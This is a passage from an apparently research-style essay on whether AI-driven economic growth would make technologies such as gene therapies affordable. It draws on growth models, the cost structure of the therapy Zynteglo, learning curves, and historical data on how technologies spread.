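Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate future growth. In the simulation, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it once assuming that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and once assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

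| | Past pattern continues | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones gave somewhat higher figures for the fast case in a talk in May 2026, with growth reaching 13% in 2040. Neither version is a forecast. The fast simulation starts around 2020 with growth of more than 4%, about twice the actual rate, so 2060 only roughly indicates how long a growth explosion could take under favourable assumptions.

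In the long run, growth falls to 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people, but explodes if machines can do every task. If the past pattern continues, though, the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. For anyone waiting for a technology during that time, how quickly machines take over tasks matters much more than whether a few tasks always need people.

The slow case is also closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate condition for explosive growth, similar to the M in the discussion of automated research. With their numbers, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. They estimate that the rate has been 1.7% for private business and about 4% for computers. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the economy has been above or below the threshold.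 Near the threshold, though, growth accelerates so slowly that it makes little difference for several decades.

### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, apply a similar task model to a much shorter period. Each of their scenarios specifies how much work AI can affect, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. The gain in TFP is approximately

labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × saving per task

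In the "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30% of the tasks that people do, and firms use it for 40% of that work. Where they use it, costs fall by 36%, which enters the formula as 0.45 because the formula uses logarithms. With labour's share at 60%, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more, because automated tasks need machines and investors respond to higher returns by supplying about 14% more capital.

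Compared with an economy without AI, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. People can move into physical and personal work, which AI does not affect in this model, but finding a job in a new occupation takes time.

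The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and even the extreme one is not an upper limit, because they all leave out rapid progress in robotics. In the model, AI speeds up research only slightly, raising the stock of ideas by 0.6% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

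They also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. The model gives results close to the substantial scenario when the median answers are used as inputs.

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.71% over ten years, comes from much the same multiplication. Each figure in the substantial scenario is less than twice his, but together they produce a gain about four times as large, in less time. His inputs reflected what AI could do and what it cost in the early years of chatbots, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a useful reminder that people have to use AI for a task before it can add to output.

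### What experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey from the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether people would expect faster growth if AI became much more capable. Its respondents were economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

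For that scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. These are large changes, but far from explosive growth. On average, the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also finds that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement. But the survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, not what people use it for, and the survey included a reminder that regulation and other obstacles could delay its use. Two people who accept the same scenario may therefore expect machines to do very different shares of the work.

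Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion to the economists in the survey. The first two of their five assumptions, fast automation of the whole economy and continued high spending on what machines make, amount to saying that weak links must disappear. They expect several kinds to persist:

- messy jobs that are hard to automate completely
- services that customers want from another person
- scarce physical inputs

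If people spend most of their extra income on these, growth slows even while machines produce everything else in abundance.

In theory, very fast growth doesn't require all five assumptions to hold. In Binder's calculation and in Korinek and Suh's 18% scenario, accumulating machines is enough to produce it, without an explosion in technology. Very fast growth is much harder to get without the first two assumptions.

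Moll has also bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, he stakes $40,000 and Andrew Ho stakes $200,000 that there will be no year of 15% growth by 2033, against a total of $60,000 from MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas is not part of the bet. The bet will not settle whether weak links prevent explosive growth later, because someone who expected 10% growth in 2033 and 30% in 2040 could also side with Moll and Ho.

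### If workers move, or machines do everything

The 19% gain from automating all cognitive work applies if the people who did it produce nothing afterwards. If they instead move into the remaining jobs and are as productive there as everyone else, the number of people doing those jobs doubles. With σ at 0.3, the gain then rises to 48%, even if the rest of the economy has no more equipment than before. Once investors have doubled that equipment as well, output is 138% higher than at the start.

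This reply greatly weakens the smallest estimates, but it is more convincing over decades than over a few years, because an accountant may take years to become a competent electrician and some displaced workers will retire instead. The gain in output also happens only once. Even a 138% gain, spread over 20 years, adds about 4.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that each new idea in Jones and Tonetti's simulation improves machines at every task, so nobody can direct research at the tasks that hold the economy back. Coey argues that in reality those tasks would become relatively expensive, giving companies strong reasons to automate them first. Coey also suggests treating AI workers as a separate kind of labour that people can accumulate, and giving more weight to the progress of the past three to five years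 than a model fitted to decades of data can.

A high price gives people a reason to look for a way to automate a task, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which developers have worked on for more than 20 years since a well-known competition in 2005. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, however, the incentive can be strong enough for automation to continue until capital alone produces everything.

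If machines can do every task, no human weak links remain. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and growth explodes in their simulations when it happens. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) therefore argues that nearly all of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor predicts that this will happen around 2030, followed by growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's slow case implies that robots will reach this level in the 2040s or later.

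Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and thinks the others would not hold back industrial expansion. Those other tasks may not limit the number of factories, but GDP also includes care and teaching. If people spend a growing share of their income on these services, GDP could grow slowly even while factory output soars.

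The blog's further claim that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human goes too far. If energy or land is scarce and other inputs cannot replace it, a low σ limits output just as before. But people can build power plants much faster than they can raise and train workers.

Most people on both sides could therefore accept the same equation. With 80% of tasks automated, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for today, the economy grows by about 2% a year. If all of them were automated, it could grow explosively. The two sides disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining fifth, and whether they will ever do all of it. The elasticity determines how much growth speeds up along the way, and how much a delay in automating the last few tasks holds it back.

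### What current growth figures can show

Moll and Imas put current US growth at about 2% a year, in line with the long-run average. Korinek and colleagues assume growth would be 2% without AI, with TFP contributing 1 percentage point. Economists have found some possible effects of AI on jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI.

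The weak-link argument predicts growth of about 2%, but for now the rival view predicts much the same. Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes after 2027. They say today's muted effects are consistent with both a modest future and the beginning of an extreme one.

A single year of fast growth would also be weak evidence, because growth of 4% could come from a boom in building data centres, before AI has made the rest of the economy more productive. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Growth near 2% in 2030 would be strong evidence against the extreme scenario's 15% and against the 6% or more in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. It would be much weaker evidence about the 2040s, because a few slow tasks could still be holding growth down despite rapid progress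 in all the others.

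## Whether a larger economy makes a given technology affordable

Even if machines take over the slow tasks and output grows by 30% a year, whether people can afford a particular technology still depends on its price and on the income of whoever pays for it. In an economy that spends half its income on factory goods and half on medical care, doubling the quantity of goods raises output at the old prices by 50%, even if doctors treat no more patients than before.

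### Learning curves

Growth can lower prices by giving producers more practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubled. The relationship, known as Wright's law or the learning curve, is

unit cost = C × X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative production, C is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, is 1 − 2^(−b). Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a rate of about 20% for solar panels, which makes b about 0.32.

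If cumulative production grows at g a year, cost is multiplied by (1 + g)^(−b) every year.

| Yearly growth of cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost, 10% learning rate | Yearly fall in cost, 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% |

For the household waiting for a $1 million treatment, a 20% learning rate would shorten the wait from 198 years to 149 at 2% growth, and from 15 years to 11 at 30%. This assumes that production of the treatment grows at the same rate as the economy and that its price falls in proportion to its cost.

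The gain would come more slowly for an old product. If production has long grown by 2% a year, producers have already made about 51 times their current annual output. If growth then jumps to 30% a year, that total takes almost ten years to double, so the cost falls by only about 20% in the first decade.

### Fast learning in a slow economy

A new product can become affordable without much economic growth, because its output can grow much faster than the economy. Between 1976 and 2019, the world's cumulative solar capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts to almost 580,000, or by 40% a year, and the price of panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. Capacity doubled nearly 21 times in those 43 years. If it had grown by 3% a year, like the world economy, this would have taken about 490 years.

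Production of solar cells grew by 29.6% a year between 2014 and 2025, according to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026). This is roughly the growth rate that defines explosive growth, and solar reached it while the economy as a whole grew about a tenth as fast. The price of battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or by 16% a year, according to a chart by McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at the energy analysts BloombergNEF.

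Faster general growth would do more to speed the deployment of products that already dominate their market. Companies installed 697 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, which brought the total to about 2,950. If they installed the same amount every year, the total would double in a little over four years, but the next doubling would take more than eight. An economy growing by 30% a year would need far more electricity, which could keep the doubling time from lengthening.

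Wright's law may also overstate how much extra production lowers costs. Falling prices attract buyers, so they could cause higher production instead of resulting from it. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies and found that a learning curve usually predicts costs no better than a constant yearly decline. Production of most of them grew so steadily that the two patterns are almost impossible to tell apart. The Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered weapons for the war regardless of price. Our World in Data describes a study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer in which weapon prices fell faster as wartime production grew, and more slowly once demand shrank. This is good evidence that production can lower costs, at least for mass-produced goods.

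The prices of many technologies do not fall exponentially with production. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Nuclear power has not had the steep price decline of solar power either, and *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) attributes this difference to solar panels being much simpler.

Even for solar power, panels are only part of the cost of a power plant. Electricity from new solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026). Total solar capacity rose by about 31% that year, so a 20% learning rate applied to the whole plant would have lowered the cost by 8%. Jäger-Waldau cites a different estimate, $36 for plants with fixed panels, a new low. He notes that wages, interest rates, regulation and the cost of connecting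 to the grid strongly affect a plant's cost in any one place.

### What becomes more expensive

Those local costs are examples of what economists call cost disease. Suppose a factory worker's output rises tenfold and a nurse's stays the same. Hospitals still have to raise nurses' wages to keep them from leaving for better-paid work, so an hour of nursing becomes more expensive relative to factory goods.

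Suppose a treatment costs $100, half for manufactured supplies and half for nursing. Each year, average income and nurses' wages grow by 10%, while the supplies get 8% cheaper. After ten years, the supplies cost $22 and the nursing $130, so the price has risen to about $152. Average income is 2.6 times as high, so the treatment takes a 42% smaller share of it than before. For someone whose income has not grown, the treatment costs about 50% more. Nursing still takes the same share of an average income as at the start, however cheap the supplies become.

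Partial automation can make this worse. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones attributes this to the parts of their job that computers have not taken over. If machines could do all of a radiologist's or a nurse's work as well as a person, and patients accepted them, the price of care would depend on the price of the machines.

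Land and permits are different because building more machines does not create more of them. If incomes rise tenfold and a city's land area stays the same, buyers can bid about ten times as much for it. In a growing number of countries, permits and grid connections now hold up solar power more than panel prices do, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026).

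A boom also raises the price of anything that producers cannot supply quickly. SolarQuarter (2026) reported that a shortage of gas turbines nearly doubled the capital cost of new gas power plants in the United States. But a product can still get cheaper when its materials become more expensive. Battery metal prices rose in 2025, yet pack prices fell by 8%, partly because manufacturers switched to a cheaper chemistry, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Overcapacity and fierce competition also lowered pack prices, so not all of the fall came from learning. Shortages of turbines or metals should ease as suppliers expand or buyers find substitutes, but a shortage of city land will not.

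### The price of one gene therapy

Zynteglo, made by Bluebird Bio, treats beta thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, in patients who would otherwise need regular transfusions. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory adds a working gene, and a hospital returns the cells to the patient after chemotherapy. Its US list price is $2.8 million, and about 1,450 Americans could use it, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *Making Genetic Therapies Affordable and Accessible* (2023). Treating all of them over seven years would mean treating about 200 a year.

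Bluebird's own costs are not part of that estimate, but Kliegman, Zaghlula and colleagues (2024), in *A roadmap for affordable genetic medicines*, model what a therapy of this type would have to cost if its developer only wanted to recover its spending with a moderate return. They assume:

- $1 billion for research, including failed projects, with investors earning 8% a year
- $200 million for a manufacturing plant
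- $75 million a year for fixed production costs and marketing
- seven years of sales in which to recover the investment

With 200 patients a year, the price would be $1.68 million. That price can be split into parts using the model's results for other plant costs and patient numbers. The table subtracts these parts from Zynteglo's list price and adds the cost of hospital care, which the list price leaves out. *Exploring Affordable Curative Therapy for Sickle Cell Disease in Africa* provides the hospital figure, which is the median cost of a comparable stem-cell transplant in rich countries.

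| Part of the cost | Estimate per patient | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Making each dose | $101,000 | 3% |
| Manufacturing plant | $178,000 | 6% |
| Fixed production costs and marketing | $505,000 | 16% |
| Recovering research spending | $889,000 | 29% |
| Margin above these costs | $1,127,000 | 36% |
| Hospital care | $289,000 | 9% |

The margin is the least certain figure. If only 117 patients a year received the therapy, the $2.8 million would just cover the costs in the model, leaving no margin. But development costs do not seem to determine drug prices. The Innovative Genomics Institute cites a study of 60 new drugs that found no correlation between their prices and companies' research spending.

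**Manufacturing.** Robots and better methods could make production much cheaper. A Canadian programme already makes CAR-T therapies, which reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, for a tenth of the commercial cost. But if the costs in the first three rows of the table, including marketing, fell to zero and the company passed on the whole saving, Zynteglo's list price would fall by only 28%.

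Spreading the cost of research over more patients would lower the price. In the same model, a therapy for 10,000 patients a year needs a price of only about $133,000. Economic growth would not increase the number of Americans with a rare inherited disease, but it could let patients in poorer countries afford the therapy. AI could also make research cheaper, which would reduce the second-largest part of the total.

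Very fast growth could push this part of the cost up as well. If investors could earn 30% a year by building robots, they would want a similar return from drug research. Repaying $1 billion in equal instalments over seven years would then cost $357 million a year, compared with $192 million at 8%. Research would have to become almost twice as efficient to keep the price from rising.

Hospital care is the part that cost disease affects most. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay for jobs such as nursing is about a third higher than without AI. Hospital care would become cheaper only if machines took over much of the work on the ward.

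Companies often justify the prices of gene therapies by the health the therapies provide. US analysts typically value a year of healthy life at $50,000 to $150,000, so a therapy that adds 20 such years could justify a price of up to $3 million. Kliegman and colleagues point out that cheaper production does not necessarily lower a price set this way. If people also pay more for a year of health as they get richer, the price could rise as fast as income, and the therapy would not become more affordable while the company had no competitor. Competition could change that, but US law gives drugs for rare diseases seven years of exclusivity, and faster growth would not shorten that period. At 30% growth a year, the economy would become six times as large in those seven years.

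Growth would therefore probably lower the cost of making Zynteglo more than it would lower the price. The share of the price that covers research could fall a lot if AI did most of that research, but the largest share depends on competition and how hard buyers bargain.

### Whose income rises

In the same extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing from the extra output. The figures on Anthropic's companion page imply that capital owners, who receive about 40% of US income today, would have about 81% more income in 2030 than without AI. They would receive all of the additional $10.9 trillion a year, about twice what the country spent on health in 2024.

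Many people own some capital, but a few own most of it. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. A rise in capital income therefore does little for most households' ability to pay.

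Growth in a household's budget can do more to make a technology affordable than all the price reductions that come from learning. If the $1 million treatment gets 8.1% cheaper every year, a household whose $20,000 budget grows by 30% a year can afford it after 11 years, compared with 46 years if its budget doesn't grow.

Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the income more widely once AI can do every essential task. In their framework, AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. A tax on the use of AI might therefore raise money for a while but would eventually bring in very little. They consider two policies more likely to last:

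- **Universal basic income** gives everyone a regular payment, which the government would finance by taxing capital. The payment has to rise with capital income, or it soon becomes irrelevant in a fast-growing economy.
- **Universal basic capital** gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. It grows with the capital stock automatically, but people must not be able to sell their share, or ownership would become concentrated again.

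Both would work better if countries cooperated, because owners can move capital abroad to avoid taxes. The framework shows which kinds of income a policy has to reach, but it leaves out how people and markets would respond. No country has introduced a permanent universal basic income.

New technologies are harder for poor countries to afford. If foreigners own the AI and the robots, the income goes abroad, and a poor country's government may be unable to tax it. People there can still benefit from lower prices through trade. Africa's solar capacity grew by more than 45% in 2025, to 35 watts per person, as cheaper panels and batteries allowed more people to buy their own. At that rate, Africa would reach the current world average of 368 watts per person in a little over six years if its population stayed the same.

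Gene therapies have not followed the same route. *Looking ahead*, an article on the ethics of gene therapy for sickle cell disease, reports that these treatments cost more than $1.5 million in rich countries and that many African countries have no national health insurance. Companies rarely apply to sell them in poorer countries. Where average income is $2,000 a year, $1.5 million is 750 years' income. Growth confined to rich countries would not change that unless the price fell.

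### Private purchase and public provision

Hardly any household could pay $3.1 million for Zynteglo and the hospital care it requires. But treating 200 Americans a year would cost about $620 million, or less than $2 per US resident. For rare diseases, spreading the cost across the population can therefore do more to make treatment affordable than decades of growth.

The same price would be much harder to pay for a common disease. The Innovative Genomics Institute estimates that 58,000 Americans have sickle cell disease and 2 million have a form of age-related blindness for which companies are developing a gene therapy. At $2.8 million each, treating everyone once would cost about $160 billion for sickle cell disease, or 3% of a year's US health spending, and $5.6 trillion for the blindness, more than the country spends on health in a year. In the cost model, treating 10,000 patients a year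 would lower the cost to $133,000 each, because research and plant costs would be spread over more people. Treating everyone with the blindness would then cost about $270 billion.

Private insurance also shares costs, but US insurers examine expensive treatments closely. They generally cover treatments priced between $50,000 and $250,000 without extra scrutiny. If Zynteglo's price stayed at $2.8 million and the $250,000 limit rose with average income, the limit would reach the price after 122 years at 2% annual growth and about nine years at 30%. Public insurance does not guarantee access either. Several state Medicaid programmes, which insure Americans on low incomes, set stricter conditions for gene therapies than the drug regulator does.

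A government that buys for a whole country can often negotiate a lower price. The haemophilia therapy Roctavian costs $2.9 million in the United States and $1.5 million in Germany. A discount of that size improves affordability as much as almost doubling the buyer's income. But lower prices may discourage companies from developing new treatments. Kliegman and colleagues accept that there might be fewer new treatments, but argue that more people would benefit from the ones that existed.

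Public budgets also depend on how heavily governments tax the incomes that grow. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. In the extreme scenario for 2030, its revenue would be 20% higher than without AI, while GDP would be 32% higher. If a health service received a constant share of tax revenue, its budget would grow more slowly than the economy unless the government taxed capital more heavily.

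## How new technologies have spread in the past

People don't all start using a new technology as soon as they can afford it. The share of possible users who have it usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to adopt it. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, cites a study by Grübler of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. That measure leaves out the slow start, so the time from invention is longer.

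Whether faster economic growth would shorten the time a new technology takes to spread depends on why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) describes two leading explanations. People may adopt a technology as they learn about it from earlier users, or they may already know about it and adopt it once it costs less than it is worth to them.

### Learning from other users

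If people adopt only after hearing about a technology or seeing it work, adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from. Later there are many, and in the end hardly anyone is left to persuade. The marketing researcher Frank Bass wrote this as an equation in 1969:

new adopters per year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

In the Bass model of how technologies spread, p is the rate at which people adopt on their own, for example because of an advertisement, and q is the influence of existing users. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.4, adoption reaches 10% of eventual users after about 4 years, 50% after 9 and 90% after 14. The model doesn't include income, so if economic growth rose from 2% to 30% while p and q stayed the same, the technology would still need about ten years to go from 10% to 90%.

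When p is close to zero, Bass's equation gives a logistic curve, which takes 4.4/b years to go from 10% to 90%, where b is the speed of adoption. In 1957, Zvi Griliches fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid corn seed through 132 American farming districts. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reviews his study, among others. Hybrid seed raised yields by about 20% and needed no new machinery. Adoption took 4 to 12 years to go from 10% to 90%, and was fastest in the Corn Belt, where farmers gained most.

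Hybrid seed reached 10% of corn land in parts of Iowa in 1935, during the Great Depression, so a cheap and profitable technology can spread within a few years without a booming economy. Parts of Alabama did not reach 10% until 1949. Seed companies had to breed a separate variety for each region and had more reason to start where sales would be most profitable.

Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, nearly all of which required expensive equipment. It took between 0.9 and 15 years for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8 years. Adoption was faster when the innovation was more profitable and slower when it cost more relative to a firm's assets. Mansfield also tested whether adoption was faster in industries with growing sales. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant,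 though with only twelve innovations, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Growth could still speed up this kind of adoption by making a technology more profitable. In Mansfield's equation, b rises by 0.53 if an innovation pays for itself three times as fast as firms require instead of twice as fast. If b was 0.5 before, spreading from 10% to 90% of firms would take 4.3 years instead of 8.8.

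### When price and income cross a threshold

Suppose that everyone knows about a machine, and that each household buys one once the price is no more than a certain share of its income. Adoption reaches 10% when the richest tenth of households can afford the machine, and 90% when all but the poorest tenth can. If a household just above the poorest tenth earns an eighth as much as one just inside the richest tenth, its income has to rise eightfold relative to the price for adoption to go from 10% to 90%.

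The earlier formula for an expensive treatment, with R equal to 8, gives the time this takes. The last column shows the learning example for comparison.

| Growth of all incomes | Years from 10% to 90%, price fixed | Price falling 5% a year | Price falling 20% a year | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 105 | 29 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 14 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 7.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 10 |

The spread of a technology usually depends on both learning and income, because a household has to know about a machine and be able to pay for it. If incomes grow 2% a year and the price stays fixed, households take far longer to become able to afford the machine than to learn about it. At 30% growth, learning takes longer, so even faster growth would speed adoption only a little. The last buyers wait longer if poorer households' incomes grow more slowly than everyone else's.

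Buyers may also wait for a better or cheaper model. Hall and Khan point out that the choice is between adopting now and adopting later, and that uncertainty about the benefits is a reason to wait. Manuelli and Seshadri's study of farm tractors includes a related cost, the money buyers lose on a machine when newer ones become cheaper.

If a $100,000 machine loses 10% of its usefulness each year and the money spent on it could have earned 5% interest, using it for a year costs about $14,300 when the price of new machines is steady. If new machines get 20% cheaper every year, the cost is about $31,400, because the owner can resell the old one for much less. An interest rate of 30% with steady prices has nearly the same effect. Explosive growth could bring both rapidly falling prices and high interest rates. But with prices falling 20% a year, the yearly cost would be back to $14,300 after about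 three and a half years, so the higher cost is a reason for only a short delay.

### How long countries have waited

Adoption curves for single countries leave out the years between a technology's invention and its arrival. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

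Records of first use rarely exist, so Comin and Hobijn infer when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its usage curve. In their model, use grows very fast just after the technology arrives and then more steadily. If growth in use is slowing sharply in one country and hardly at all in another, the country with the sharp slowdown probably started later. Before comparing the curves, they remove the effect of total output and output per person, since a richer country would buy more of most things.

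The method often fails to give a plausible adoption date. In their earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology, but for nearly a third of these, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention. They kept 836 estimates, with an average adoption lag of 47 years and a median of 35.

Their model also contains an assumption about income that matters a great deal here. A company brings in a new production method when the profits it expects are worth at least the one-off cost of introducing it. In a larger economy the profits are higher, but Comin and Hobijn assume that the cost is higher in the same proportion. The size of the economy therefore cancels out, and

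lag = c × ln(1 + b) / γ

Here b stands for barriers to adoption, and γ (gamma) is the rate at which new versions of the technology become more productive. The constant c depends on how quickly a method becomes cheaper to adopt as it falls behind the newest one. A country with higher output uses more of a technology but does not get it sooner.

Because this is an assumption, the 45-year average can't show that growth has no effect on the lag. The formula implies that if technology improved ten times as fast, γ would be ten times as high and the lag would be a tenth as long, which is the same division by ten that Davidson made for electrification. It also implies that growth that came only from adding more machines of existing kinds would leave the lag unchanged. Comin and Hobijn's estimates treat γ as constant, so they don't test either implication.

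Other work by Comin and Hobijn links income to earlier adoption, but not clearly. According to Stokey, their 2004 study of 23 developed countries found that countries adopted technologies earlier when their people were richer, better educated and more open to trade. A 2006 version of their later paper attributed lags mainly to poor education and a lack of trade. Rich countries usually have good schools and trade a lot, so it is hard to tell how much income matters by itself.

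Lags depend more on the technology than on the country. In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%, with another 11% shared between the two. Differences between countries, including income, therefore explain at most 29% of the variation, counting the shared part.

### Why lags have become shorter

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend this work to newer technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They cover 31 technologies and 139 countries and find an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates.

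| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars have long lags for recent inventions, partly because the lags are measured from such early versions. The lag for electric cars is counted from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973, decades before batteries could compete with petrol. The solar cell of 1954 worked, but panels stayed expensive for decades. These lags are largely the time it took for the technology to become good and cheap enough. The internet, by contrast, could use existing telephone lines and computers.

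Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. The lag shrank at almost the same rate for technologies invented before and after 1950, although the world economy grew much faster after 1950 than in the decades before. This is weak evidence that faster growth was not the main cause of the shorter lags.

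New technologies have also spread faster among American households over time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses data on electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and other products to estimate that the time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Higher incomes, roads, power lines and broadcasting may have helped. Faster income growth can't explain the change, because the growth rate of US incomes hardly changed over the period.

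Both trends probably overstate how much faster new technologies now spread. Epoch AI counts only products that eventually reached 70% of households, so it doesn't yet include recent products that are spreading slowly. WIPO's data on 4G end in 2023, so they can't include any lag longer than 14 years.

### Early arrival and limited use

A country can also have a technology for a long time and use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri distinguish when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years. Over two centuries, lags fell faster in the rest of the world than in 17 rich, mostly Western countries, so the gap in arrival dates shrank, but the gap in how intensively countries used each technology grew.

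In an example from an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013), Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in adopting steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States in adopting computers. But relative to the size of their economies, Indonesia used ships about two-fifths as much as Britain did, and Vietnam used computers about a fifth as much as the United States did.

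On average, countries outside the rich group use a technology 47% as intensively as those in it, even after allowing for their lower incomes. Comin and Mestieri assume that use rises in proportion to income, so in their model a country that became ten times as rich would use ten times as much of a technology even if its intensity stayed at 47%. Relaxing this assumption hardly changes their estimates of adoption lags, but that doesn't test whether faster growth would shorten a lag.

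Fink and colleagues find that the gap in intensity between developing and advanced economies has closed for mobile networks. For 4G, developing economies reach 135% of the advanced-economy level. However, these figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

### Countries and households that grew rich quickly

Places where incomes rose fast provide a more direct test. Vehicle ownership in urban China grew by almost 40% a year between 2000 and 2010, according to *Powering up China*, which compounds to about a 29-fold increase. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year in that decade, or 2.6-fold overall.

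Income thresholds can explain why ownership grows faster than income. Very poor households spend extra money on other things, but many start buying refrigerators and cars once their income passes a certain level. If incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same inequality as in the threshold example, ten years of 10% growth raise ownership from 1% of households to about 12%. If the price also falls by 5% a year, ownership reaches 30%. Thresholds can therefore produce increases as fast as China's, although easier credit and new roads may also have contributed there.

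The best evidence that the speed of income growth matters comes from Mexico. Gertler, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The Demand for Energy-Using Assets among the World's Rising Middle Classes*, studied households in Oportunidades, a government programme that paid cash to poor families. The resulting large increases in income had little to do with the families' own choices, so the study can separate cause and effect better than a comparison of countries can. Appliance purchases depended on both the level of income and how fast it grew. In an earlier version, Gertler, Shelef and colleagues (2013) report that the programme led to more purchases when the money arrived over a shorter time.

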